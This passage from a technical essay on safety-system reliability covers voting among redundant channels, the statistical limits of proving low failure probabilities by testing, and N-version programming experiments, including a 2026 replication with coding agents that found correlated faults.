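| Two-out-of-two | 0.02 | 0.000001 | 0.019 | 0.0001 |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.0003 | 0.000003 | 0.0012 | 0.0001 |

With independent channels, each two-channel design greatly reduces one type of error, either failing to act or acting wrongly, and roughly doubles the other. Two-out-of-three voting reduces both compared with a single channel, and makes false actions over 300 times rarer.

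Correlated errors remove most of this gain. If the channels share a tenth of their errors, two-out-of-three voting misses four times as many demands and acts falsely 34 times as often as it would with independent channels. In a two-channel design, correlation slightly reduces the type of error that adding the second channel makes more common, because errors that coincide affect fewer occasions.

Physically separate sensors can still err together, because the cause may be in the scene they observe. For example, the same reflected sunlight can reach three flame detectors in separate housings. *Distributed Binary Detection over Fading Channels* (2015), which compares ways for a network of sensors to reach a joint decision, reports that letting sensors exchange information before they vote makes each vote more reliable, but that this advantage shrinks as the noise in their readings becomes more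 correlated.

Voting also guards against false actions caused by broken equipment. Suppose each channel has a breakdown that falsely signals a shutdown twice per million hours, and 5% of these breakdowns affect all the channels. By Ye's formulas, a one-out-of-two system then shuts the plant down falsely about once in 29 years, and a two-out-of-three system about once in 1,100 years. Almost all of the two-out-of-three system's false shutdowns come from shared breakdowns. Separate breakdowns rarely overlap because technicians notice a false shutdown signal more easily than a dead channel and can repair the fault within hours or days. Lundteigen and Rausand warn that the beta factor for missed actions may not suit false ones, since the causes can differ. For example, a seized actuator stops a valve from closing but cannot make it close too early.

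### When real demands are rare

Consider an air-defence battery that tracks 100,000 harmless contacts (objects on its radar, including aircraft) and 10 hostile ones. With the single channel's error rates, it engages about 100 harmless contacts and 10 hostile ones. Ten out of every eleven engagements are therefore wrong, although the channel classifies 99.9% of harmless contacts correctly. With two-out-of-three voting and independent channels, the expected number of wrong engagements falls to 0.3. If a tenth of the errors are shared between channels, the expected number is about 10, so about half of all engagements are wrong.

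*The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) uses a similar example to explain why developers and operators often disagree about a detector. An imaginary cargo scanner examines 10,100 items, of which 100 contain explosives. It finds 90 of them and raises a false alarm on 5% of the harmless items, which looks good to the developer. But that 5% is 500 items, so only 15% of the alarms the operator sees are real.

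Operators who see mostly false alarms may stop responding or switch the alarm off. Cazares cites press reports that in 2006, air traffic controllers at Los Angeles International Airport turned off a warning system's sound after a false alarm, and that two days later a turboprop taking off narrowly missed a regional jet. Ye also warns that operators who lose trust in a shutdown system may bypass it, sometimes permanently. A false action can thus lead to a later failure to act, so a threshold calculation that counts only lost production underestimates the harm from false actions.

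Some false actions are dangerous in themselves. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of an airbag that inflates while someone is driving. A car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Even an orderly false shutdown stresses equipment and exposes the plant to the hazards of restarting.

### Small chances over many decisions

If a machine has a one-in-a-million chance of acting wrongly each time it decides, the chance that it makes a million independent decisions without a wrong action is 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one wrong action is about 63%. Keeping that chance below 1% would require an error probability of about one in a hundred million per decision. These figures are the same whether one machine makes all the decisions or a thousand machines make a thousand each.

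When errors are rare and independent, the chance of having none is e^(−m), where m is the expected number of errors. The battery with two-out-of-three voting and independent channels averages 0.3 wrong engagements per 100,000 harmless contacts, so the chance of at least one in that many contacts is 26%. Over a million contacts, the chance is 95%. False actions can accumulate even during years when nothing hostile appears, whereas missed actions accumulate only when real demands occur.

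Successive decisions are often not independent. A detector that takes ten readings a second makes 864,000 decisions a day, but a reflection that causes one error will probably cause another a tenth of a second later. If a million decisions produce one false action on average, but false actions come in bursts of ten, the chance of at least one burst in those million decisions is only about 10%. When a detector runs continuously, it may be unclear what counts as one decision. Cazares notes that testers then often report false alarms per unit of time, area or distance instead of a probability.

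### Reducing both errors at once

Lowering the threshold for acting on the same evidence makes a machine less likely to fail to act but more likely to act wrongly, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both errors requires more information, from better sensors, additional sensors or more time.

Combining sensors by a yes-or-no vote discards information, because a reading just above the threshold counts as much as one far beyond it. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which combining the sensors' raw evidence works better than combining their votes, but requires more communication over better links. In the bell-curve model, averaging three independent channels raises d′ from 5.42 to 9.38. With the threshold set for the same rate of false actions as two-out-of-three voting, missed actions would fall from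 about 300 per million demands to fewer than one. This estimate depends on the exact shape of the curves almost five standard deviations from the average, where there is rarely enough data to check it. Averaging is also vulnerable to a broken sensor with an extreme reading, which would count as only one vote in a voting system.

A second stage of checking is cheaper because it examines only what the first stage flags. In Cazares's example, a more expensive scanner checks the 590 items that set off the first alarm. False alarms fall from 500 to 20, and 81% of the remaining alarms are real. But the second scanner misses two explosives that the first one found, so the total missed rises from 10 to 12.

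Lowering the threshold of the first stage can compensate for this. Suppose the battery's first sensor operates at the 2.33 setting, where it misses 0.1% of hostile contacts and flags 1% of harmless ones. An independent sensor with the same error rates checks every flagged contact, and the battery fires only if both classify a contact as hostile. The battery then misses about 0.2% of hostile contacts and engages 0.01% of harmless ones, compared with 1% and 0.1% for the original single channel. The second sensor has to examine only about 1,010 of the 100,010 contacts. This calculation assumes that the second sensor classifies flagged contacts as accurately as any others. Cazares's figures depend on a similar assumption, with a false-alarm rate of 4% in the second stage against 5% in the first. In practice, flagged contacts are the ones that most resemble threats, so a second sensor of a similar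 type may do worse.

Waiting for more evidence can also reduce both kinds of error. A sensor with a d′ of 2 and a threshold midway between the averages makes each kind of error 16% of the time. Averaging four independent looks doubles d′ and reduces both errors to 2.3%, and nine looks reduce them to 0.13%. If each look is a four-second radar sweep, nine take 36 seconds, in which an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers nine kilometres. A correct decision that comes too late is still a failure to act. Sequential tests, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, reduce the average delay by taking another look only while the evidence is inconclusive.

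More radar sweeps average out random noise, but they do not help distinguish an airliner from an attacking aircraft when the two have the same speed and course. The air-defense battery then needs another kind of evidence, such as a reply to a radio call, and has to allow time for the airliner's crew to answer.

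## How low a failure probability can testing show

Component failure rates don't include the effect of programming and specification mistakes. Engineers can measure that effect by putting the finished system through many realistic demands and counting how often it fails. A good protective system will usually handle them all, so engineers need to know how low a probability of failure on demand (PFD) a run of successes can support.

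### Counting tests without a failure

If the true PFD is p and the tests are independent, the system passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Engineers who want to claim a PFD of at most p choose n so that a system no better than p would rarely get through. For 95% confidence they allow it a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), or about 3/p

For 99% confidence they allow it a 1% chance, and n is about 4.6/p.

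| PFD to support | Tests without failure, 95% confidence | Tests without failure, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.00001 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

The same multiples apply to systems that run continuously, with hours in place of tests. Demonstrating a rate of one failure per 10 million hours requires 30 million failure-free hours for 95% confidence and 46 million for 99%, according to *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015).

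Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence means an unacceptable system would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that the system has a 95% probability of being acceptable. To calculate that probability, an assessor must also state how likely different PFDs were before the test.

Good systems often fail the test too. A program with a true PFD of 0.0005, half the permitted 0.001, has only a 10% chance of passing all 4,603 tests. To have a good chance of passing, it needs a PFD of about 0.0001, a tenth of the permitted value, and even then it fails more than a third of the time.

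### What the count takes for granted

The formula assumes that the tests are independent. If the test engineers test the plant's shutdown program with pressure curves in groups of ten near-copies, 4,603 tests may provide little more evidence than 460. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier work in which even small correlations between successive results significantly affected what an assessor could claim.

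The tests must also follow the operational profile, the range of situations the system will meet and how often it will meet each. A program's reliability depends on how it is used. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives the example of operating systems, whose reliability can vary greatly from one site to another. If pressure does not peak between 10 and 12 bar in any test, the tests will not reveal the plant's wrongly specified limit, however many are run.

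A person or a program has to judge each test result. For thousands of tests, it is normally a program, called a test oracle. An oracle that misses half of all failures doubles the number of tests needed. An oracle written from the faulty specification will accept the wrong limit, just as a proof test does.

Finally, the system must stay the same during and after the tests. Many protective systems have an advantage here because they return to a fixed starting state after each demand. Ladkin and Littlewood require this reset for treating demands as separate trials, since data left in memory could otherwise let one demand affect the next.

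### The billion-hour problem

Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, made the best-known argument about the limits of testing in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They examined the targets for aircraft controls. At one failure per billion hours, a single unit under test would run for about 114,000 years on average before its first failure. Their example is ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. The first failure would then take over 1.1 million years on average with one unit, and 114 years with 10,000 units.

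Running the tests faster than real time helps only some systems. Flight controls process ten or more inputs per second, so an hour of flight contains at least 36,000 chances to fail, and the probability of failure on each input must be correspondingly low. A system that receives one input a day has far fewer chances to fail. If each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that such a system would need 1.3 years of testing to meet the same target, compared with 1.1 million years for the flight controls. They call this estimate optimistic because slow systems usually do more work per input and somebody still has to check the answers. The calculation is still encouraging for shutdown systems, which are rarely called on and have far looser targets.

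One proposed way around this limit was the reliability growth model. Programmers test a program until it fails, repair the fault and continue testing, and the model extrapolates the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six experimental programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth, and on the fitted curve each repair cut it by a factor of about four. At that rate, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aviation target, and the later faults cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

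Records from real software show a similar pattern. Littlewood reports that a command and control system's estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 seconds during debugging. This less than fourfold gain took almost twelve times as much testing. The faults that cause frequent failures appear early, and the rest are harder to find and improve reliability less when removed. In a study of large IBM systems, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure once in 5,000 years of use.

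Repairs create a further difficulty because the latest one may have introduced a new fault. Littlewood's cautious answer is to treat the repaired program as new and restart the count. Salako and Muhammad describe a stricter rule, from Littlewood's earlier work with David Wright, that still counts the failure and assumes the repair had no effect. For a claim that needs 4,602 successes without a failure, the stricter rule requires 9,229 demands in total if one fails. Restarting the count takes at most 9,204, and far fewer if the failure comes early.

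The other hope was to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let them vote. Suppose three versions each give a wrong answer once in a million runs and run once a second. If they fail independently, the chance of a wrong majority during an hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, Butler and Finelli can say only that it lies between zero and about 1%. (Experiments have found that separately written versions fail together more often than independence predicts.)

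Testing also cannot establish whether versions fail independently when failures are this rare. In one example, each version fails once per 100,000 hours, and joint failures occur once per 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and an engineer might conclude that the versions were independent. The failure rate calculated on that assumption would be over 300 times too low. Measuring joint failures directly takes as long as testing one extremely reliable program, so using several versions does not avoid the need for such long tests.

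Butler and Finelli saw two options, relaxing the reliability targets or giving up on experimental proof that systems meet them, and found neither attractive. Their argument is about proving reliability before a system enters service. Littlewood notes that some systems have achieved very high reliability in use, but that nobody could have demonstrated it beforehand.

### What other evidence can add

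Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 using Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate (the "prior") and revises these probabilities as results come in. They showed that if a system has run for some number of hours without failure, an assessor with no useful prior knowledge can give it only a 50:50 chance of running that long again without failure.

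For separate demands, if every PFD between 0 and 1 seems equally likely at the start, the chance of handling all of the next m demands after k successes and no failures is (k + 1) ÷ (k + m + 1). After 4,602 successes, this gives 99% for the next 46 demands, 82% for the next 1,000 and 50% for the next 4,603. If a test lasts only a few thousand hours, nearly all the confidence in a prediction about a billion hours has to come from other evidence.

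Littlewood found each of the main candidates weak. Good development practice is necessary, but there was surprisingly little data on how reliable the resulting products are, and such data would describe only the average product. A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification can contain a mistake, and an assessor who finds one learns nothing about how often the program fails. Even a valid proof does not protect against a wrong specification.

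Experts can still weigh these kinds of evidence together. The British nuclear power station Sizewell B has a software-based primary protection system of about 100,000 lines of code. The evidence for it included the development process, intensive testing and an analysis of the code without running it, which was then the largest exercise of its type, though some of the more complex code could not be analysed. The original requirement was a PFD of 0.0001, but the experts agreed that the evidence supported only 0.001. Engineers re-examined the safety of the whole plant and found that 0.001 was sufficient. According to Littlewood, a statistical test on the scale needed to show 0.0001 was carried out after licensing.

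### Starting from a limited belief

A full prior assigns a probability to every possible PFD, and few assessors can justify that much detail. When tests produce no failures, the invented details can decide the result. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only the parts of the prior they can defend. The method then uses the prior that gives the most pessimistic result among all those consistent with these parts.

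Suppose an assessor of the shutdown program is 80% confident before testing that its PFD is at most 0.0001, and wants to be 99% sure that it is at most 0.001. The worst prior puts the whole 80% at exactly 0.0001, the highest value the belief allows. It puts the other 20% just above 0.001, where the program is unacceptable but hardest to catch. After n successes, the probability that the program is acceptable is:

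0.8 × 0.9999^n ÷ (0.8 × 0.9999^n + 0.2 × 0.999^n)

This reaches 99% after 3,564 successes. An assessor who starts at 90% needs 2,663, and one who starts at 50% needs 5,103, more than the 4,603 of the classical test. The comparison with the classical test is only rough because the two kinds of 99% have different meanings. The theorem that Zhao and colleagues prove also shows that for any claim stricter than 0.0001, the guaranteed confidence is zero however long the test runs, because the whole 80% might sit at exactly 0.0001.

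The worst prior depends on what is being predicted. Salako and Muhammad study the probability that a system will handle future demands without failing. An assessor who considers every PFD equally likely needs 4,602 successes to predict with 99% probability that the next 46 demands will succeed. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities this prior gives to a PFD below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000, the same prediction takes 46,861 successes.

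The tenfold difference arises because the worst prior, by their formula, puts almost all its weight on a PFD near 0.00024. A program with this PFD has a 1.1% chance of failing in 46 demands, just over the limit. Successful tests have to shift probability from this PFD to lower ones, which started with almost none. The assessor who used the full prior had ruled this case out by assumption.

According to Zhao and colleagues, an initial figure such as 80% would come mainly from the share of similar systems that went through similar checks and turned out to be free of safety faults. They would lower the figure for doubtful data and raise it after successful simulations. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* addresses the same problem using the operating experience of earlier similar systems.

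Evidence from earlier systems has the same statistical limit as testing. Showing with 95% confidence that no more than one such system in a hundred has a fault would take 299 earlier systems, all fault-free, by the formula in the table. Few industries have that many comparable systems. Zhao and colleagues also point out that even a long record cannot show whether a system has no faults or has faults that very rarely cause failures.

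### The probability of perfection

Another reply to Butler and Finelli applies to systems with two different channels, either of which can bring the plant to a safe state. Sizewell B, for example, backs up its complex software with a much simpler hard-wired system. A very simple channel might have no faults, though nobody would believe that of 100,000 lines of code. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, use this difference to avoid assuming that the channels fail independently.

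Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. The system misses a demand only if both fail, and B can fail only if it has a fault. So the system's PFD is at most the probability that A fails and B has a fault. Whether B has a fault is settled before any demand arrives. Once an assessor knows A's PFD, learning that B has a fault does not change the chance that A fails on a randomly chosen demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

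system PFD ≤ (PFD of A) × (probability that B has any fault)

Suppose the chemical plant's computer has a PFD of 0.001 and there is a 1% chance that its simple backup trip contains a design fault. The bound is 0.00001. Demonstrating this by testing the whole system would take about 460,000 failure-free demands, against about 4,600 for the computer alone. The bound is pessimistic, because it assumes that a faulty B fails on every demand that defeats A. (It leaves out hardware breakdowns, which need their own term.)

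Multiplying two PFDs would not be safe in the same way, because some demands are harder than others. If A fails, the demand is more likely to be a hard one, so B is also more likely to fail. Whether a fault exists, by contrast, does not vary from one demand to the next.

Nobody knows the two numbers exactly, so dependence returns through the assessor's beliefs about them. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that both teams misunderstood the hazard. In that case A's PFD is 0.0055 and B has a fault with probability 5.5%; otherwise the figures are 0.0005 and 0.5%. The averages are still 0.001 and 1%, but the average of the product is 0.0000325, more than three times the 0.00001 obtained by multiplying the averages. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under assumptions they consider plausible, an assessor can allow for this with three estimates instead of a full description of the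 beliefs.

A wrong limit that both channels take from the same document also makes B imperfect, so the 1% estimate has to cover mistakes in the specification as well as in the wiring.

Perfection is also a strong claim to make from limited evidence. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. For example, if such a channel may fail once in a million demands, adding one in a million to the product keeps the bound valid.

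The argument also works for continuous control. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, apply it to computers that must finish each calculation by a deadline. Channel A runs all the software, and engineers estimate its timing by measurement. Channel B runs only the critical part, on simpler principles, so engineers can calculate its longest possible running time. If A misses a deadline once per 1,000 hours and there is a 1% chance that the calculation for B is wrong, the system misses a deadline at most once per 100,000 hours. They argue that the assessor's beliefs about the two channels are independent because measurement and calculation go wrong for different reasons. They also assume that the deadlines are short enough, but a mistake in the requirements could make them too long for both channels at once.

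### Relying on past use

Many companies would rather point to years of trouble-free service than pay for new tests. IEC 61508 recognises "proven in use" arguments, and one of its annexes gives initial guidelines on the statistics. Ladkin and Littlewood find this annex sparse and sometimes misleading. Assessors told Ladkin of developers who simply enter their operating hours and read off a safety integrity level.

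In a typical case, a company has logged about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system, more than twice what the formula requires, and wants to use the system in a level 3 safety function. Ladkin and Littlewood object that an operating system carries information forward from startup to shutdown, so one trial consists of all the inputs it received in between, and such a sequence will almost never recur. They insist that the inputs in the new use must have the same distribution as in the old one, and they doubt anyone could show this for an operating system.

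They write as if the logged inputs would have to occur again, which is more than the statistics require. A random sample supports conclusions about cases outside it, just as a poll does about people who were not asked. They are right that the inputs must come from the same distribution, and they give good examples of how this can fail. Some software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its safety job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, and that combination may never appear in the old records yet occur now and then in the new plant. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a jammer.

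The lower the claimed probability of failure on demand (PFD), the more closely the old and new uses must match. If one in 10,000 demands in the new use is of a type that never occurred in the old one, the PFD may be higher by up to 0.0001. That hardly matters for a claimed PFD of 0.01, but it could make a claim of 0.00001 false. The records must also include every failure, even those that another breakdown hid at the time.

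### Where testing is practical

Showing with 99% confidence that a failure probability is no more than one in a million takes about 4.6 million tests. That many tests would be impossible for a nuclear warhead but is easy for some programs. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes an automated test of a control algorithm already in military service. Each processor core ran 320 tests a second and spent most of that time checking the answers. At this speed, one core would complete 4.6 million tests in four hours.

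If a program has few enough possible inputs, testers can try them all and don't need statistics. Ashmore considers a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags, which allow about 134 million combinations. A 32-core computer could try every combination within a day. For a larger program that monitors a plant, it may be enough to try every input that should trigger a shutdown. This would rule out missed shutdowns by the program, but other methods would be needed to check for false shutdowns.

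He also argues that rough figures are useful. Engineers often assume an absurdly low failure probability for software, such as 10^−31. Suppose a program and a mechanical device back each other up, the device fails once in 100 demands, and a third part fails once in 100,000. If the program's failure probability is set at 10^−31, the third part appears to be the weak point. If the evidence for the program supports only one in 100, the program and device together fail once in 10,000 demands and deserve attention first. An estimate within a factor of ten is enough to show this.

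Ashmore's optimism has limits, most of which he states himself. The tests cannot reveal wrong requirements, the test computer must behave like the real one, and software that runs continuously would need 4.6 million hours of testing. For small programs that act on demand, the number of tests is no longer the main obstacle. At Ashmore's speed, even showing a failure probability of one in a billion per demand would take about five days on 32 cores. But engineers would also have to know the operational profile to within about one demand in a billion, and they cannot get that knowledge from more computing.

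### What standards ask for

IEC 61508 relies on good practice to guard against systematic faults. It gives software the same safety integrity level as the function it serves and recommends development methods for each level. Ladkin and Littlewood find it odd that the standard sets a numerical target for the whole function but does not require a demonstration that the software meets its part of that target. They knew of very few such demonstrations. DO-178B, the 1992 software standard for civil aviation, set no numerical requirement, on the grounds that the available methods for estimating the probability of remaining errors did not give sufficiently trustworthy results.

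Its successor, DO-178C, lists 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for the least critical of the four levels it covers. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, offer an explanation of how such a list could support a claim about failures. On their theory, meeting more objectives gives certifiers more confidence that the software has no serious faults at all. If that probability is P, and a faulty program would fail on each flight with probability q, then:

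chance of n flights without failure = P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n

Only the second term shrinks as flights accumulate. If P is 90%, the software has at least a 90% chance of never failing in the fleet's lifetime, whatever the value of q.

Test flights improve the short-term prediction. Suppose P is 90% and the aircraft completes 1,000 flights without a software failure. Even with the worst possible q, the chance that the next 1,000 flights are also free of software failures is 97%, compared with 50% for an assessor with no prior knowledge. For the next 9,000 flights, it is 93%. Rushby and colleagues suggest that certifiers in effect rely on this. They need enough confidence only for the first months of a small fleet, when the prediction depends most heavily on P. Successful flights in those months then support a prediction for a larger fleet.

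Rushby and colleagues proposed estimating P either by asking certifiers how many of a hundred approved programs would ever fail because of a given type of mistake, or by counting approved programs that have never failed in service. They acknowledged that both methods have weaknesses. A single failure would prove that the program has a fault, so P would no longer be grounds for confidence in it. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who has assumed only P must then accept a worst-case probability of zero for future success, however many flights succeeded before the failure.

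## Controlled experiments on whether separate versions fail separately

N-version programming is meant to make voting work against programming faults, which identical copies of a program share. Several teams write a program to the same specification without communicating with each other, every version runs on each input, and a voter accepts the majority answer. Chen and Avižienis proposed the method in 1978 as a software counterpart to voting among redundant hardware.

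How well combining versions works depends on how often they fail together. Advocates expected this to be rare. Avižienis suggested in 1984 that combining versions without the usual verification testing might both cut costs and raise reliability. Others wanted to test two versions against each other and treat any answer both gave as correct.

By the mid-1980s, some safety systems already used two separately written programs. A computer system on the Airbus A310 disconnected the automatic control of the slats and flaps if its two programs disagreed for long enough. Swedish State Railways used a system around Gothenburg that turned signals red if its two programs gave different results. Neither system could detect a mistake that both programs made in the same way at the same time.

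### Twenty-seven programs for one missile-defence problem

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first experiment designed to test statistically whether program versions fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program took up to 100 simulated radar points and checked 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then combined the answers to decide whether to unlock the launch of an interceptor. This decision was the last of the 241 yes-or-no results that each program produced.

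The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each finished program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that a shared set would not filter out common faults. All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. Knight and Leveson compared the programs' results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. The average was about 700 failures per million. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, going by the published failure counts. This happened on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and on two of them eight programs failed at once. (A failure here means an error in any of the 241 results, so wrong launch decisions may have been rarer.)

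Some of the shared mistakes were simple errors in geometry. Three points lie on a line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. This caused 231 failures in one program and only 37 in another, but the first program failed every time the second did. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not in a computer with limited precision. That fault led to joint failures on only eight inputs, so a shared fault can produce few shared failures.

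In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so having the same teachers does not explain the overlap. Knight and Leveson also doubted that the specification caused the shared faults, because they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. They suspected that some parts of the problem were harder than others. When they asked the programmers which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were very similar.

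### The dispute over method

Avižienis and several of his former students criticized the experiment for years. They called its programming process "casual" and objected to the short acceptance test, the small scale of the problem and the use of classroom programmers. They conjectured that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where six versions had 82 faults before acceptance, of which only one pair was identical.

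Almost five years after their first publication, Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They wrote that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates, and that the students had done their own testing before the 200 cases, which were only an entry requirement. They also objected that counting identical faults does not measure joint failures, because in their own data, faults in unrelated parts of two programs had often made both fail on the same input. They added that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room for diversity.

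A later group of four universities, led by NASA, produced 20 programs by a method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics took part. Its report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, supports Knight and Leveson by also rejecting the hypothesis that versions fail independently. The critics could still be right that a stricter process reduces joint failures. Knight and Leveson noted that nobody had tested this by comparing two development processes on the same problem.

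One critic objected to Knight and Leveson's definition of failure. If two of three versions are wrong in different ways, the voter finds no majority and can withhold an answer. Knight and Leveson counted this as a failure because the system had not delivered its service, but the critic did not. Whether it should count depends on whether the machine has a safe state.

Voting did help in both experiments. In Knight and Leveson's, the average failure rate fell from about 700 per million for one program to about 40 per million for a vote among three. In NASA's, it fell from 6,000 to 200 per million. Knight and Leveson concluded only that calculations that assume the programs fail independently overestimate the benefit.

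### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programs can fail together even if their authors never influence one another. Inputs differ in difficulty. Let θ be the fraction of all the versions that teams might write that would fail on a given input. If two versions are picked at random:

probability that one version fails = average of θ

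probability that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be only the square of the average failure probability. The variance in failure probability across inputs adds to this. It is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise, so randomly chosen versions never do better on average than independent ones would, and almost always do worse.

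Suppose each of the hardest 1% of inputs makes 10% of versions fail, and the other inputs cause no failures. The average version then fails on one input in 1,000. Two randomly chosen versions both fail on 10% × 10% = 1% of the hard inputs, or one input in 10,000 overall. That is 100 times the one in a million expected if they failed independently. When one version fails, the other has a 10% chance of failing too, which corresponds to a beta factor of 10%.

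Voting among three such versions fails on 2.8% of the hard inputs, or 280 per million inputs overall. This is 3.6 times better than a single version, but it would be over 300 times better if the versions failed independently. Five versions would reduce the failures to 86 per million. Adding versions does not help with inputs that more than half of versions get wrong, because the majority is then more likely to be wrong than a single version. If 60% of versions get an input wrong, a vote among three gets it wrong 65% of the time.

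According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, the model is mainly a way of understanding the problem and is hard to use for prediction, because its predictions depend entirely on the variance, which engineers can rarely estimate.

Littlewood and Miller generalised it in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. They let the teams use deliberately different methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty:

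probability that both fail = (average of θ for A) × (average of θ for B) + covariance of the two

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In the example, if each method has its own 1% of hard inputs and the two sets do not overlap, the versions never fail together. But the pair does better than independence only if fewer than one in a hundred of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, so even a small overlap cancels the advantage. Experiments are needed to show whether teams can find methods that differ this much.

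### Coding agents repeat the experiment

N-version programming was rare because of its cost. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) says that N versions cost around N times as much as one, and notes that language models have now made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, which are language models equipped to write, run and correct programs. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language (Pascal, Python or Rust). They then tested the 48 programs that passed 200 acceptance cases on a million random inputs.

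| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures per million, average program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Failures per million, average vote among three | about 40 | 131 |
| The same, if independent | at most 1.5 | at most 0.45 |

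The last row follows from the average failure rates. A vote among three independent programs fails when at least two of them fail together. There are three possible pairs, and the product of two different programs' failure rates is on average no larger than the square of the average rate. For the agents, this gives at most 3 × 0.000387² = 0.00000045, or 0.45 failures per million. The actual average of 131 per million is about 290 times that limit.

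Voting reduced failures about 18-fold for the students' programs but only threefold for the agents', even though the agents' programs had 3.7 times the expected number of joint failures and the students' had ten times. The count of joint failures is misleading here because it treats an input on which two programs fail the same as one on which twenty fail. Nine tenths of the students' joint failures in 1986 involved two, three or four programs, while the agents' involved many more at once.

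Most of these failures came from one mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost on a line, a small circle can contain them, but the circle through all three is enormous. Changing the programming language did not prevent this mistake. The Pascal programs, the Python programs and the Rust programs each had 419 joint failures, when between 3 and 24 would be expected if the programs failed independently. In 121 of the 210 pairs where both programs failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

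The published totals match a simple model in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs and other joint failures have little effect. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 5,406 contain at least two of those 18 programs. If each such group fails 419 times, the average over all groups is 130.96, and Ron and colleagues report 130.99. This is the Eckhardt–Lee model with a single class of hard inputs, on each of which 37.5% of versions fail. Voting among three versions lowers the chance of failure on those inputs only from 37.5% to 31%.

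Much of the drop from 387 to 131 instead comes from one bad program, which accounts for 10,469 failures, more than half the total. The other 47 programs average 173. Voting removes nearly all the failures such a program would cause, because the two sound programs grouped with it outvote it.

In the million tests, 11,844 of the groups, or 68%, never failed. But 10,296 of these contained at least two individual programs that never failed, so the vote could not have failed. Only the other 1,548 groups avoided failure because their faulty versions failed at different times.

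Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. The results are good evidence that a vote protects against picking a bad program by chance, but weaker evidence that three versions are worth having once somebody has tested the candidates properly, since 27 single programs did just as well as the best groups. A fault that causes 419 failures per million has a 95% chance of showing up within about 7,200 random tests. The experiment also covers only one specification, with one attempt per combination, and the models had overlapping training data.

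### Twelve models on 224 problems

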